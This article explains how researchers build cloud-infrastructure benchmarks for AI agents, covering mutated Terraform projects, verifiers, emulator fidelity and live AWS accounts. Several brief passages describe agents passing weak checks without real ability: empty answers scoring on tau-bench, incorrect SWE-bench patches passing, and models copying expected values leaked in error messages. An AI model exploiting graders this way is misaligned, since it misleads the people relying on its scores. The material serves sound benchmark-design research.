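# Building AI-agent benchmarks by altering open-source projects and deploying them on live cloud accounts

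## What these benchmarks are made of

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks with a fixed way of deciding whether an agent has done them. An agent is a language model that uses tools to read files and run commands, and keeps working from the results until it stops or runs out of time. In 2025 and 2026, university groups and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, published benchmarks for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases that organisations rent. Some builders make a controlled change to a real open-source project and deploy the altered version in a real cloud account. They grade the agent by comparing its work with a state they already know is correct.

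### Task, environment, agent and verifier

Every agent benchmark has four parts. The task is an instruction with a criterion for success, such as "the web server cannot reach its database; find the cause and repair it". The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change, such as a folder of code, a simulated shop or a cloud account. The agent is a model plus the program that runs its commands and returns the results, so every score reflects the two combined. The verifier is the program or judging model that decides whether an attempt passed.

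Groups use different terms for much the same parts. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair failing systems, defines a problem as an environment, an interface through which the agent observes and acts, a set of faults, and "oracles" (verifiers). AWS (2026) describes each case in its benchmark, aws-bench, as a question in plain language, a defined state of the cloud resources and a ground-truth answer.

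A verifier's result can depend on whether it checks the transcript of an attempt or its outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the two. An airline's AI agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A verifier that inspects the outcome can still pass an agent that lacks the ability being tested. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a rigorous score. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports a pass if and only if the task succeeded. They give τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, as an example of a benchmark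 that violates task validity. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and an agent that returned nothing passed them. That agent scored 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The same problem can arise in infrastructure work, where the right response to some requests is to change nothing.

### A small Terraform project and its three forms

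Infrastructure as code is the practice of declaring in text files which cloud resources should exist and having a tool create them. The most widely used tool is HashiCorp's Terraform, which has a 62 percent market share according to Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. AWS has its own tool, the CDK, which lets engineers declare resources in an ordinary programming language such as Python.

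A small Terraform project might contain a private network, one virtual machine (a rented computer that shares physical hardware with others) and a firewall with one rule, which lets encrypted web traffic reach the machine on port 443:

```
resource "aws_vpc" "main" {
  cidr_block = "10.0.0.0/16"
}

resource "aws_subnet" "main" {
  vpc_id     = aws_vpc.main.id
  cidr_block = "10.0.1.0/24"
}

resource "aws_security_group" "web" {
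  vpc_id = aws_vpc.main.id
  ingress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_instance" "server" {
  ami                    = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type          = "t3.micro"
  subnet_id              = aws_subnet.main.id
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
}
```

The first two blocks create the network and the range of addresses within it that the machine will use. "Security group" is the AWS name for a firewall of this kind. Terraform works out the order of steps from the references between blocks, so it creates the network and the firewall before the machine that depends on them.

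Once someone has deployed the project, it exists in three forms: the files, the resources in the cloud account, and the state file. The state file is a text file that Terraform writes as it creates resources. It records that the block `aws_instance.server` corresponds to, say, the machine with the identifier `i-abcd1234`, along with that machine's attributes when Terraform last checked. Terraform needs this record because AWS assigns the identifier when it creates the machine, so the files do not contain it. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags attached to the resources, which failed because some resources, and some whole providers, do not support tags.

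The third form is the set of resources in the cloud. Yang and colleagues stress that there is no central record of these. Each resource has its own interface for reading its state, and a user must know that a machine exists before querying it. HashiCorp adds that many providers offer no way to query several resources at once, and that each query takes hundreds of milliseconds. A benchmark builder therefore can't check the account against the right answer with a single lookup. The builder must decide which resources to query, and anything left off that list will not be checked.

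### Plan, apply and drift

Two commands, plan and apply, connect the three forms. HashiCorp's reference page *terraform plan command* describes a plan as three operations. Terraform reads the current condition of the resources it already manages, compares the files with that, and proposes the actions that would make the cloud match the files. A plan changes nothing. For the small project, before anyone has deployed it, the plan would end with "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". Apply carries out the actions, after which a new plan should report that there is nothing to do. With the right option, the plan command returns the exit code 0 for no changes, 2 for changes and 1 for an error, so a script can check the result without interpreting any text. The result holds only for the moment the plan ran, since somebody else may alter the system afterwards.

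People often change deployed cloud resources without editing the files that define them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that the provider's web console, command-line program, programming libraries and Terraform all call the same underlying interfaces, but changes made through one workflow aren't visible in another. From interviews with a major cloud provider, Yang and colleagues learned that engineers bypass their files to get the fastest fix during an outage, to tune performance from a dashboard instead of changing code for every trial, and to turn on logging they mean to be temporary while debugging.

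Suppose the small project is running, and during an outage an engineer uses the web console to add a firewall rule for port 22 so they can log in to the machine. The cloud now has two firewall rules, but the files declare only one. This difference is called drift. Because Terraform treats the files as correct, its next plan will include removing the extra rule, and an engineer who applies that plan without reading it will close the port again.

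HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* sets up a similar case on a real account. The reader creates a virtual machine whose firewall group permits remote login, then uses the command line to replace that group with one that opens port 8080 instead. An ordinary apply would now try to reverse the replacement. To keep the new group, the reader adds it to the files and then imports it, which records the existing resource in the state file under a declared name. A last apply re-attaches the original group, so the machine has both.

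The tutorial's reader has to import the new group because Terraform did not create it. If the engineer in the outage had also started a second virtual machine from the console, the plan would not have shown it, because the state file has no entry for that machine and Terraform does not search the account for resources it has never managed. The extra firewall rule shows up only because the small project lists its rules inside the firewall's own block. If the project defined each rule as a separate resource, which Terraform also allows, the plan would not show a rule added by hand. An empty plan therefore shows that the files agree with the resources on record, but the account may contain others.

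### Why the builder makes the change

All this makes infrastructure work hard to grade. An agent's closing report is a claim about the outcome, like the airline agent's message. The files it has written are better evidence, but they can look right and be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a failed attempt in which an agent had to import an existing resource into Terraform. The import step requires an identifier made of two names joined by a colon. The agent wrote `RootAccUsage:/aws/cloudtrail/flask-micros`, which has the names in the wrong order, a mistake that a person skimming the change would probably have missed.

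A verifier that checks whether the files and the cloud agree also needs an independent account of how they should have been brought into agreement. In the same study, the general-purpose agent used as a baseline sometimes concluded that it should deal with drift by applying the old files again. Doing this to the small project would have made the files and firewall match perfectly, but it would also have removed the engineer's rule, which the task was to preserve.

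A system can also appear to work while it is still faulty. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InfraBench* that a service may become reachable again even though its configuration will not survive a restart, or another machine in the cluster has lost data. A check that only tests whether the service responds would miss both problems.

The builder can avoid these difficulties by making the change. The builder takes a real project, the base project, and mutates it, in the small example by adding the rule for port 22 and the second machine. The builder deploys the result to a cloud account and records it as the ground-truth state. The agent receives the original files, along with whatever logs and tools the benchmark allows, and has to bring the files up to date. When it stops, the verifier compares its result with the ground-truth state. In other benchmarks the mutation is a fault,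 such as a wrong port number in a running service, and the agent has to restore the system rather than update the files. In both cases the builder knows the right answer before the agent begins, because the builder caused the difference, so nobody has to work it out by inspecting each attempt by hand. Using an open-source project also gives the benchmark the modules, naming habits and tangled dependencies of code written for real use, which invented exercises usually lack.

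### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have planted known changes in systems for about half a century. Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed in 1971 and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published in 1978, evaluates a program's tests. A tool makes many small alterations to the program, such as turning an "and" into an "or", and runs the tests on each altered copy. A good set of tests fails on most of the copies. Fault injection is of similar age and evaluates how a system copes with faults. It began with hardware, where engineers short-circuited connections on a board, and later tools used software to corrupt memory or drop network packets. Agent benchmarks also plant changes, but use them to evaluate the agent that has to deal with them.

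The other kind of benchmark they build on is the repository benchmark, which draws its tasks from real code. SWE-bench, from 2024, has more than 2,000 issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and an agent must resolve each one by editing the project. In its checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, an attempt passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Anthropic reports that scores on that subset rose from 40 percent to more than 80 percent within a year. However, Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the subset's tasks with an incorrect patch.

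Benchmarks for infrastructure code followed. A research poster from AWS (2025) lists IaC-Eval, which has 458 requests to write Terraform from scratch, and presents SWE-InfraBench, which has 100 Python CDK tasks graded by unit tests. Unit tests work well when the result is a file. They are less useful for drift because, as Yang and colleagues observe, no runnable test defines the right repair, which depends instead on what has happened to the cloud. The ground-truth state therefore fills the role of SWE-bench's test suite.

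### Four recent systems

The fullest published example of the method is the evaluation of NSync, an agent system from the University of Michigan and AWS that updates Terraform files after drift. Yang and colleagues built 372 cases from five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources, and ran the cases on live AWS infrastructure.

AWS's aws-bench, released as a research preview in July 2026, also uses a live provider. It creates its resources in real, disposable AWS accounts, according to InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks* (2026). AWS published no baseline scores with it.

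SREGym, by contrast, doesn't require a cloud provider account. It sets up its own live clusters with Kubernetes, the standard software for running packaged programs across a group of machines. Its 90 problems inject faults into applications on those clusters. The faults range from a wrong port number to failing disk sectors.

InfraBench has 12 tasks, which run in containers, on virtual machines or directly on physical servers at CloudLab, a testbed for computer-systems research. Gao and colleagues plan to expand it to between 40 and 60 tasks centred on managed cloud services, but their published results include none of these.

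## Choosing where the tasks run

Live cloud accounts are slow, cost money and let an agent do real damage. Builders therefore have good reason to look for a cheaper environment where they can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table lists the main options, from the cheapest to the one most like a live cloud account.

| Where the task runs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
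| Text or plan of the files | Invalid code, broken references, resources that do not match the request | Anything that goes wrong while the provider creates the resources |
| Unit tests on a generated template | Wrong settings, missing links between resources | Whether the provider accepts the template and the result works |
| Emulator | Calls in the wrong order, wrong state after a change | Behaviour that the emulator lacks or copies wrongly |
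| Self-hosted cluster | Faults in running software, networks and disks | The provider's own services, permissions and limits |
| Live account | The provider's actual behaviour on the day | Faults that need real users or months of operation |

### Checks that deploy nothing

Comparing the text of the agent's files with a reference answer is the simplest check, but it works badly because two differently written Terraform files can create identical resources. In the small project described earlier, an engineer could declare the rule for port 22 inside the firewall's block or as a separate resource, and a text comparison would fail one of them. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, reject text-similarity scores for this reason.

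A plan is more informative. IaC-Eval first requires Terraform to produce a plan from the model's files without an error. A policy checker called Open Policy Agent then compares the planned resources, and the links between them, with a specification of what the user wanted. The second step matters because valid code can describe the wrong infrastructure. When Nekrasov and colleagues gave a model structured information about Terraform's resources, 75.3 percent of its answers passed the first step, but only 62.6 percent passed both. Passing both still doesn't show that AWS would create the resources, because Terraform can plan a virtual machine that the account has no permission to start.

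Unit tests on a generated template are the next step up. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks tested this way, built from 34 codebases that use the AWS CDK. A CDK program produces a template, a file that lists every resource with its settings, and AWS creates the resources from it. The tests read only the template, so they need no account.

To make a task, a language model reads a codebase, picks a block of code to hide, and writes an instruction and tests for it. The hidden block has to pass the tests. Two other models then criticise the task, checking among other things whether the tests would reject a valid solution that differs from the original, and human engineers make the final decision. Even with this help, an engineer finished only about five good tasks a day. One of the resulting instructions is to create a web interface with an address called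 "items" that accepts POST requests, which send data to a server. A test can confirm that the template contains the address and connects it to the right function, but it can't send a request and check for a response.

Twenty models had one attempt at each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 34 percent, and OpenAI's o3 solved 23 percent. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Between 40 and 85 percent of the errors, depending on the model, were syntax errors, mostly wrong uses of a resource's properties.

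Models scored much higher on a second attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64 percent after Tarasova and colleagues showed it the full error messages and test results. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also received pages of AWS documentation, reached 65 percent. But the messages often contained the exact values that the tests expected, so a model could copy the answer without understanding the fault. An engineer would see only the cloud provider's own errors.

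The tasks are also narrower than most infrastructure work. The standard prompts tell the model only to add lines, so it never has to remove a faulty setting. Tarasova and colleagues warn that code that passes may still be inefficient, misconfigured or insecure when deployed.

### The case for an emulator

An emulator accepts the same requests as the cloud provider but runs on a local machine, so the agent's tools need only a different address. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a program requests a virtual machine, a basic emulator records a name, state and location for it but creates no machine. Some emulators now do more. The March 2026 release of LocalStack, one of the most widely used AWS emulators, starts real containers when a user requests a fleet of virtual machines, according to the company (LocalStack, 2026).

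The December 2025 rework of IaC-Eval shows why a benchmark builder might prefer an emulator to AWS. The original benchmark called AWS even though it only planned resources. Anyone repeating it had to manage an account and credentials, and a mistake during development could have created real resources. AWS's limits on request rates also often slowed the runs. Nekrasov and colleagues replaced AWS with the emulator LocalStack and corrected errors in the reference scripts. Their version needs no AWS account, one run can't contaminate the next, and an account's settings and restrictions no longer affect the result.

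These are large advantages for a benchmark, because its scores are of little use if nobody else can reproduce them. An emulator also contains the damage when an agent deletes the wrong thing. Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), a post by the group behind the learned-emulator paper, proposes a "Cloud Gym" where agents could learn to manage infrastructure without running up a large bill. Ordinary software teams already test on emulators. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues found that nine of the ten cloud-dependent open-source projects they examined ran their automated tests this way.

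### Missing services and wrong answers

Emulators have two weaknesses: they leave out much of the cloud, and some of what they include behaves differently from the original.

A count by Bhatnagar and colleagues shows the scale of the first problem. Moto, an open-source emulator that LocalStack has used as a backend, supported 236 of 731 calls, about a third, across four AWS services. It supported 39 of 57 calls for the database DynamoDB, 177 of 571 for virtual machines and their networks, 15 of 58 for managed Kubernetes, and 5 of 45 (11 percent) for AWS Network Firewall, where a program could create a firewall but not delete it. The later Project Vera post gives the 11 percent as LocalStack's figure, but the paper gives it for Moto and reports that LocalStack did not emulate the firewall service at all. LocalStack supported 95 of more than 240 AWS services, many of them only in part.

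A builder can keep only the tasks that the emulator supports, but the benchmark will then test storage and databases more than networking, which the emulator covers least.

The second weakness, that emulators sometimes behave differently from the real services, is harder to notice. Mazhar and colleagues sent identical calls to real services and their emulators, then compared the replies and the stored data. They used LocalStack for two AWS services and Azurite, Microsoft's official emulator, for three Azure storage services. A program generated the calls, varying their parameters and order. Of 255 interfaces, 94 (37 percent) behaved differently in at least some circumstances, including 33 of 97 for S3, the AWS file store, and 27 of 53 for DynamoDB. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

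Many of the differences would matter to an agent:

- Azure deletes a storage container in the background. A program that deletes one and immediately creates another with the same name gets an error from Azure, but succeeds on the emulator, which deletes at once.
- When a program asks to restore a deleted container, Azure brings it back with its contents. Azurite returned the same reply but created an empty container.
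- S3 returns a "not found" error when a program asks for certain settings that nobody has configured. LocalStack reported success and returned an empty configuration.
- AWS refuses to delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached. Bhatnagar and colleagues cite a known fault that let the deletion succeed on the emulator.

The restored container is the most troubling case for a grader, because a verifier that checked only the replies would pass the agent even though the data was gone. Mazhar and colleagues found seven differences like this, which they could detect only by inspecting what each side had stored.

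They also ran the ten projects' test suites on both the emulator and the cloud. The results differed for 100 tests across five of the projects. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator but failed in the cloud, and the other four did the opposite. If agents' work follows the same pattern, an emulator will mostly make agents look better than they are.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Of the 100 tests, 79 come from one project, DurableTask, and 89 used Azure services. In ServiceStack, which uses S3 and DynamoDB, only 3 of 187 tests had different results. But the share of affected tests probably understates the trouble an agent would meet. A finished test suite mostly makes calls that its developers know to be valid, while an agent guesses, sends malformed requests and uses the error messages to work out what to try next. Emulators handle such requests poorly because their developers generate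 much of the code from the provider's machine-readable specifications, which leave out many of the rules. The Azure file-storage specification, for instance, limits the values of only 63 of 107 parameters. Both studies predate the 2026 releases of LocalStack, so some of the faults they found may be gone.

Much cloud work consists of getting permissions right. AWS refuses every request that no policy explicitly allows, but according to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*, every call to LocalStack succeeds without authentication unless the user switches enforcement on. skills.sh's *localstack-iam* adds that enforcement requires the paid edition. Suppose a builder creates a task in which a program can't read a file because it lacks permission. With enforcement off, the program can read the file from the start, so an agent that does nothing passes any check of whether the file is readable.

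### Keeping an emulator close to the original

A builder can reduce these errors by checking the imitation against recorded responses from the real service. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLAWSBENCH*, a benchmark of office work rather than infrastructure. They wrote imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services, because an agent's mistakes in a real mailbox may be irreversible. They then captured 169 requests and responses from real accounts and wrote 328 tests that compare the structure of the imitations' responses with the recordings.

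This exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug. In the most common, the imitation returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. In another, a change had the wrong side effects. The builders fixed all 11 and kept a log of 65 surprising behaviours of the real services. They left two known differences in place. One involves a pair of fields in calendar events, and they recorded that no verifier depends on it. They made or refreshed the recordings within two weeks of the evaluation, which matters because the real services keep changing.

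Recordings cover only the situations somebody thought to record. The Gmail imitation has 62 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) but 33 recordings. Comparing structure also would not reveal that a real deletion takes several minutes.

Running one test suite against both the cloud and the emulator goes further, because the tests can follow a whole sequence of operations. *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* describes how Alchemy, which makes an infrastructure-as-code tool, did this. Its existing tests create a resource on AWS, check it independently, change it and confirm that it has been destroyed. Alchemy ran the same tests against Floci, an open-source emulator, and assigned AI agents to fix every failure. The agents may change the emulator but not the tests. One test required a function to send the first part of its response before it finished running. AWS did this, but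 the emulator sent nothing until the function finished, so the agents fixed the emulator. By Alchemy's count, the emulator now supports 219 kinds of resource across about 39 AWS services and passes 396 tests. Alchemy still uses the real cloud for final certification.

Bhatnagar and colleagues want to automate writing the emulator too. A language model reads the provider's documentation and describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the states the resource can be in and the calls that move it between them. A strict grammar limits what the model can write. In a small trial, the resulting emulator matched AWS on 11 of 12 sequences of calls, compared with 3 of 12 when the same model wrote the emulator's code directly. It also covered all 45 firewall calls. Twelve sequences are too few to support a benchmark. Documentation can also be wrong, so the design includes a further stage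 that compares the emulator with the real cloud and corrects it.

A builder should check what an emulator's conformance claim is measured against. fakecloud, a free emulator of 33 AWS services, advertises 100 percent conformance for each, measured against AWS's own formal descriptions of its interfaces. But Mazhar and colleagues found that such descriptions often omit permission requirements and do not state whether a call finishes its work before it returns. The project also runs the tests that HashiCorp maintains for Terraform's AWS plug-in. These are more reassuring for Terraform tasks because they exercise the resources in the way that Terraform will.

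### The end of LocalStack's open-source edition

LocalStack used to offer a free Community Edition under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence alongside a paid Pro edition (InfoQ, 2026). The company ended support for the Community Edition on 23 March 2026, and current releases come as a single package that requires an account and an access token. This is a problem for benchmark builders who chose LocalStack because anyone could run it.

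LocalStack still has a free plan with functions equivalent to those of the old edition, but only for non-commercial use. A university group can therefore keep running its benchmark without paying, while a company that wants to test a commercial agent on that benchmark may need a subscription. Maintainers of open-source projects can apply for a free licence. Every user now needs a token.

A builder could instead stay on an old version of LocalStack, which would give every agent the same environment. LocalStack warns, however, that an old version gets no security fixes and grows less like AWS as AWS changes. New releases also can't load saved states from before March 2026, so a builder who distributes a benchmark's starting conditions that way would have to rebuild them all when upgrading. Several open-source replacements have appeared, including fakecloud, but they are new, and the information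 about their accuracy comes mostly from the projects themselves. A builder who switches to one should rerun the reference solutions before comparing new scores with old ones.

### Real software, with and without a provider

SREGym and InfraBench both run their tasks on a self-hosted cluster, which uses real software instead of an imitation. Kubernetes actually starts and stops the programs, a wrong port number breaks a connection, and a restart shows whether a repair lasts. AWS sells a managed version of Kubernetes, so much of what an agent does on a private cluster carries over. But a private cluster doesn't include the cloud provider's own systems, so it can test whether an agent finds a broken Kubernetes setting, but not whether the agent notices that an AWS policy is blocking the cluster from fetching its programs.

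Only a live account includes all of that, and for some tasks it costs little. Mazhar and colleagues ran 189 tests from Orleans, a Microsoft project, against Azure's storage services. Each run made more than 120,000 calls, and 500 runs cost $74.50, or about 15 cents each. Virtual machines and databases cost more than storage calls because providers charge for as long as they exist, and an agent may have to wait for each one to start.

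A live account is also the hardest environment to keep constant. The provider changes its services without consulting users, and those services have bugs. In two of the differences that Mazhar and colleagues examined, the emulator was right and Azure was wrong. When given an extremely long duration for a file lock, Azure returned an internal server error instead of rejecting the value.

### Which tasks need a live account

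A benchmark can run some tasks on an emulator and others in the cloud. Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that divides ordinary software tests this way. It runs each test on the emulator first and records the calls. If the test used an interface known to behave differently on the emulator than in the cloud, the tool discards the result and repeats the test in the cloud, unless an earlier cloud run confirmed the same sequence of calls. This eliminated all the cloud calls for one project, 30 percent of them for Orleans and none for DurableTask.

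Agents complicate the choice because they may make different calls on every attempt. A builder can still sort the tasks in advance by running the reference solution and a few plausible wrong ones on both the cloud and the emulator. If any of them produces different results, the task should run on a live account. Without such a trial, the best guide is whether the task depends on permissions, quotas, delays or the provider's networking.

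Permissions show the limits of an emulator most clearly. An emulator with permission enforcement switched on may be enough for a task with one simple policy. It is unreliable for grading tasks that combine several kinds of policy or span accounts, unless the builder has checked the same requests on AWS.

A task needs a live account if coping with quotas and rate limits is part of the work. The emulator's lack of rate limits helped in the IaC-Eval rework, where such limits only slowed things down. But if the task is to move thousands of files, an agent that floods the service with requests will succeed on the emulator and fail on AWS. Emulators also have limits that differ from the cloud's. One of the Orleans stress tests failed on LocalStack because it used up the emulator's network connections, but it passed in the cloud.

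Delays matter whenever an agent must delete, replace or rename something. On an emulator that finishes every operation instantly, an agent that never checks whether a deletion is complete will score as well as one that does. Networking tasks need to run on the live cloud provider if the grade depends on whether traffic gets through, since an emulator that only records a firewall rule can't be used to test what the rule blocks.

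Many tasks depend on none of these. Adding a resource to a CDK program to match a written request needs only a template and good tests, and an agent can fix a wrong port number in a Kubernetes service on a private cluster.

Drift tasks may not belong in this cheaper group, even though the agent's product is a set of files. An emulator would have to support every call that Terraform makes to read a project's resources, return the default values that AWS fills in, and reject mistakes such as the import identifier with its two names in the wrong order. A builder could check all this for a project that uses a few services the emulator covers well. For a large project with its own networks and permissions, deploying to a live account is probably less work than proving that the emulator is good enough.

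## Choosing the projects and the changes

After settling on a live account, a builder has to choose which projects to deploy there and what changes to make to them. Both choices limit what a score can show. A project with one network and one machine can't test whether an agent copes with code spread over many files. If every change tightens a security setting, the score is weak evidence of how well an agent would make the fixes engineers make during an outage.

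### What makes a usable base project

The project must deploy. Public code often doesn't, because a library version has disappeared or the owner left out a setting. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the server side of web applications, tests for this before creating any tasks. An agent builds each project in a container, starts the service and runs tests against the unaltered code, and projects that fail are dropped. For Terraform, the equivalent check is to deploy the unaltered project and immediately run a second plan. If that plan proposes changes, the project drifts on its own, and a verifier will count the drift as the agent's error.

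The licence must also let the builder publish altered copies, since making code public on GitHub does not by itself give others that permission. ABC-Bench used only projects under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

The projects should also differ in size and structure, as NSync's five do. The table lists them and the number of cases Yang and colleagues made from each. The no-change counts are calculated by subtraction from their published lists.

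| Project | What it sets up | Resources | Lines of code | Changes from runbooks | Handmade changes | No-change cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 | Several linked private networks | 47 | 289 | 39 | 9 | 48 | 96 |
| ssm3 | Server patching without downtime | 66 | 377 | 60 | 18 | 25 | 103 |
| flask | A web service with a database | 74 | 799 | 42 | 12 | 40 | 94 |
| live-score | An event-driven cricket score service | 193 | 1,582 | 28 | 19 | 14 | 61 |
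| mega-mesh | Networks linked across regions | 1,930 | 7,087 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | | | | 187 | 58 | 127 | 372 |

A project's structure seems to have affected difficulty more than its size did. With three attempts per case, the general-purpose baseline agent solved 89 percent of the cases for lab12, 72 percent for mega-mesh and 57 percent for live-score, which has a tenth as many resources as mega-mesh. Yang and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to modules, which are reusable bundles of Terraform code that other files call with different settings. Lab12 defines every resource directly, while in a project with modules the agent has to work out which file controls the resource that changed. The comparison is rough, since mega-mesh has only 18 cases and half of lab12's cases require no edit.

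Larger projects mainly add noise. In an average mega-mesh case, the cloud's log held 3,736 calls, of which about eight changed anything, compared with nine or ten of 183 in an average lab12 case. Larger projects also cost more, which is why Yang and colleagues ran so few cases on their largest one.

### From 763 runbooks to 372 cases

To find realistic changes, Yang and colleagues used the runbooks that AWS publishes for its Systems Manager Automation service. A runbook combines a plain-language description of a routine job, such as switching on monitoring for a virtual machine, with a script that carries it out. They started with 763 runbooks and kept 90, dropping those that only read information, needed resources none of the projects had, or had effects that Terraform could not reverse or import.

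Next they matched the 90 scenarios to the projects. They gave a language model the list of resources in one project and the description of one runbook, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the runbook could meaningfully change the project. This produced 187 matches. Some runbooks, such as the one that adds required tags to resources, matched all five projects. Other matches look forced. The model paired mega-mesh, a networking project, with a runbook that sets how long a Neptune graph database keeps its backups, so the mutation presumably had to add a database first. The instructions allowed matches that relied on resources someone could "logically" add.

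A model then read the project's files and the scenario, and wrote a mutated version of the files. Yang and colleagues chose this over running the AWS script on the deployed project, which would have been simpler, for two reasons. The scripts need the identifiers of existing resources, which differ in every deployment, so another group could not repeat the change exactly. A script also leaves no record of what the Terraform files should look like afterwards, so somebody would have to work that out by hand for every case. Mutated files specify the change and also serve as the answer. A mutation entered the benchmark only if it passed a deploy-and-revert test.

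The 58 handmade changes are rougher than the runbooks. About half of them delete something, whereas most of the runbooks add a resource or switch on a setting. One handmade change deletes the database table that the flask service reads from but leaves the service in place. Another removes the login check on live-score's notification addresses, so anyone can call them. A third moves all 16 of live-score's functions to an older version of their programming environment.

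Finally, Yang and colleagues deployed and then undid mutations from the pool to make the 127 no-change cases. The logs in these cases show a lot of activity, but the right response is to leave the files alone. Agents that edit whenever they see a change fail these cases. However, an agent that never edits anything passes 34 percent of the benchmark and half of the lab12 cases, so it helps to look at separate scores for the cases that need an edit and the cases that don't.

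The written descriptions of the mutations need checking too. One flask mutation is named for deleting a network access list, a kind of firewall, but its description is about moving files into a single folder. This doesn't affect the grade, because the verifier uses the deployed state, but anyone relying on the descriptions would miscount what the benchmark covers.

### What the filters leave out

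Yang and colleagues give an example of each kind of change they had to exclude. AWS lets a user enlarge a virtual disk but not shrink it, so a builder who enlarges one can't return the account to its starting state by applying the original files. A user can also make an image of a disk, but Terraform can't import the image. The verifier requires the agent to import every resource created outside Terraform, so no answer could pass a task that included such an image.

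Both exclusions make sense for an automatic benchmark, but engineers do enlarge disks, and a careless agent does the most harm when it makes a change that nobody can undo. The score doesn't measure how agents handle such changes. A builder could keep the disk tasks by destroying and redeploying the whole project after each attempt, which takes longer and costs more. For resources that Terraform can't import, the builder could accept a different answer, such as a report that names the resource and explains why it has to stay outside the files.

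The matching step narrows the changes further. Yang and colleagues told the model to accept a scenario if it would make a small change involving few resources, would not break anything or create a security risk, and would improve security, performance, monitoring or cost. Of the 90 runbooks, 30 belong to an AWS series that brings a resource into line with a recommended rule, for example by encrypting a message queue or blocking public access to stored files. The selection heavily favours improvements, whereas the engineers they interviewed described real drift as including urgent repairs, trial settings and temporary logging. The runbooks are still relevant to such drift, because Systems Manager Automation is one of the tools that engineers use for urgent repairs.

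Selecting small changes probably makes the benchmark easier. The baseline agent's accuracy fell as the number of calls that altered the infrastructure rose. The accuracy of NSync, which condenses the log before the agent sees it, stayed roughly level.

The benchmark also loses cases, less visibly, when the model writing the mutation can't express a scenario as Terraform code that deploys. The agent under test later has to write nearly the same code to bring the original files up to date, so the benchmark tends to leave out the cases whose Terraform is hardest for a model to write. NSync solved 97 percent of the cases within three attempts using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

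ABC-Bench offers some evidence on a narrower worry, that tasks favour the particular model that made them. An agent running GPT-5 built all its tasks, yet GPT-5 solved only 49.4 percent of them on a single attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63.2 percent. Any advantage GPT-5 gained from building the tasks was too small to put it first. The result doesn't show whether the tasks suit language models in general. Handmade changes, like those in NSync's benchmark, can help test that. If agents score much lower on changes that people wrote than on changes that a model wrote, the model's changes are probably too easy.

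### Fault catalogues, incidents and hidden code

SREGym creates its changes by combining faults with places to put them. Clark and colleagues wrote 47 fault primitives, small programs that each introduce one kind of fault, such as a missing environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts), a wrong memory limit or a failing disk read. The targets are 139 services from five applications. Some faults fit only certain services, as a MongoDB fault needs a MongoDB database, so 3,623 combinations are possible. They have validated 90 problems from start to finish, which cover 2.5 percent of the combinations.

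They can also combine several faults in one problem to produce behaviour that no single fault would cause. In one problem, a hotel-booking application gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. It receives 3,000 requests a second, which it can just about handle. A short burst of load on the processor makes requests time out, and the retries keep the application overloaded after the burst ends. Repairing the system requires understanding how the settings interact, which problems that only involve wrong port numbers don't test.

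For InfraBench, Gao and colleagues interviewed infrastructure staff at three university centres and a testbed that spans several cities, and drew on public issue trackers, cloud documentation and research prototypes. One task reproduces an incident at a computing centre that used Pelican, a system for sharing scientific data between institutions. Staff had rebuilt a server, which gave it a new cryptographic identity, but the shared registry still held the old one and clients could no longer fetch data. The agent must restore trust between the server and the registry, bring the dependent services back and close the incident record. Someone working from a catalogue of wrong settings would be unlikely to think of including that last duty. However, interviews are slow, and the benchmark has only 12 tasks.

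ABC-Bench has the most automated process for creating tasks. Its pipeline began with 2,000 repositories, and a GPT-5 agent searched the suitable ones for groups of related API endpoints. The agent wrote new tests for each group, because a project's own tests may be incomplete or out of date. It then removed the code behind those endpoints and wrote an instruction to restore the functionality. The pipeline kept a task only if the tests passed on the intact project and failed after the removal. If the tests still passed after the removal, either the agent had removed the wrong code or the tests were too weak to detect the change.

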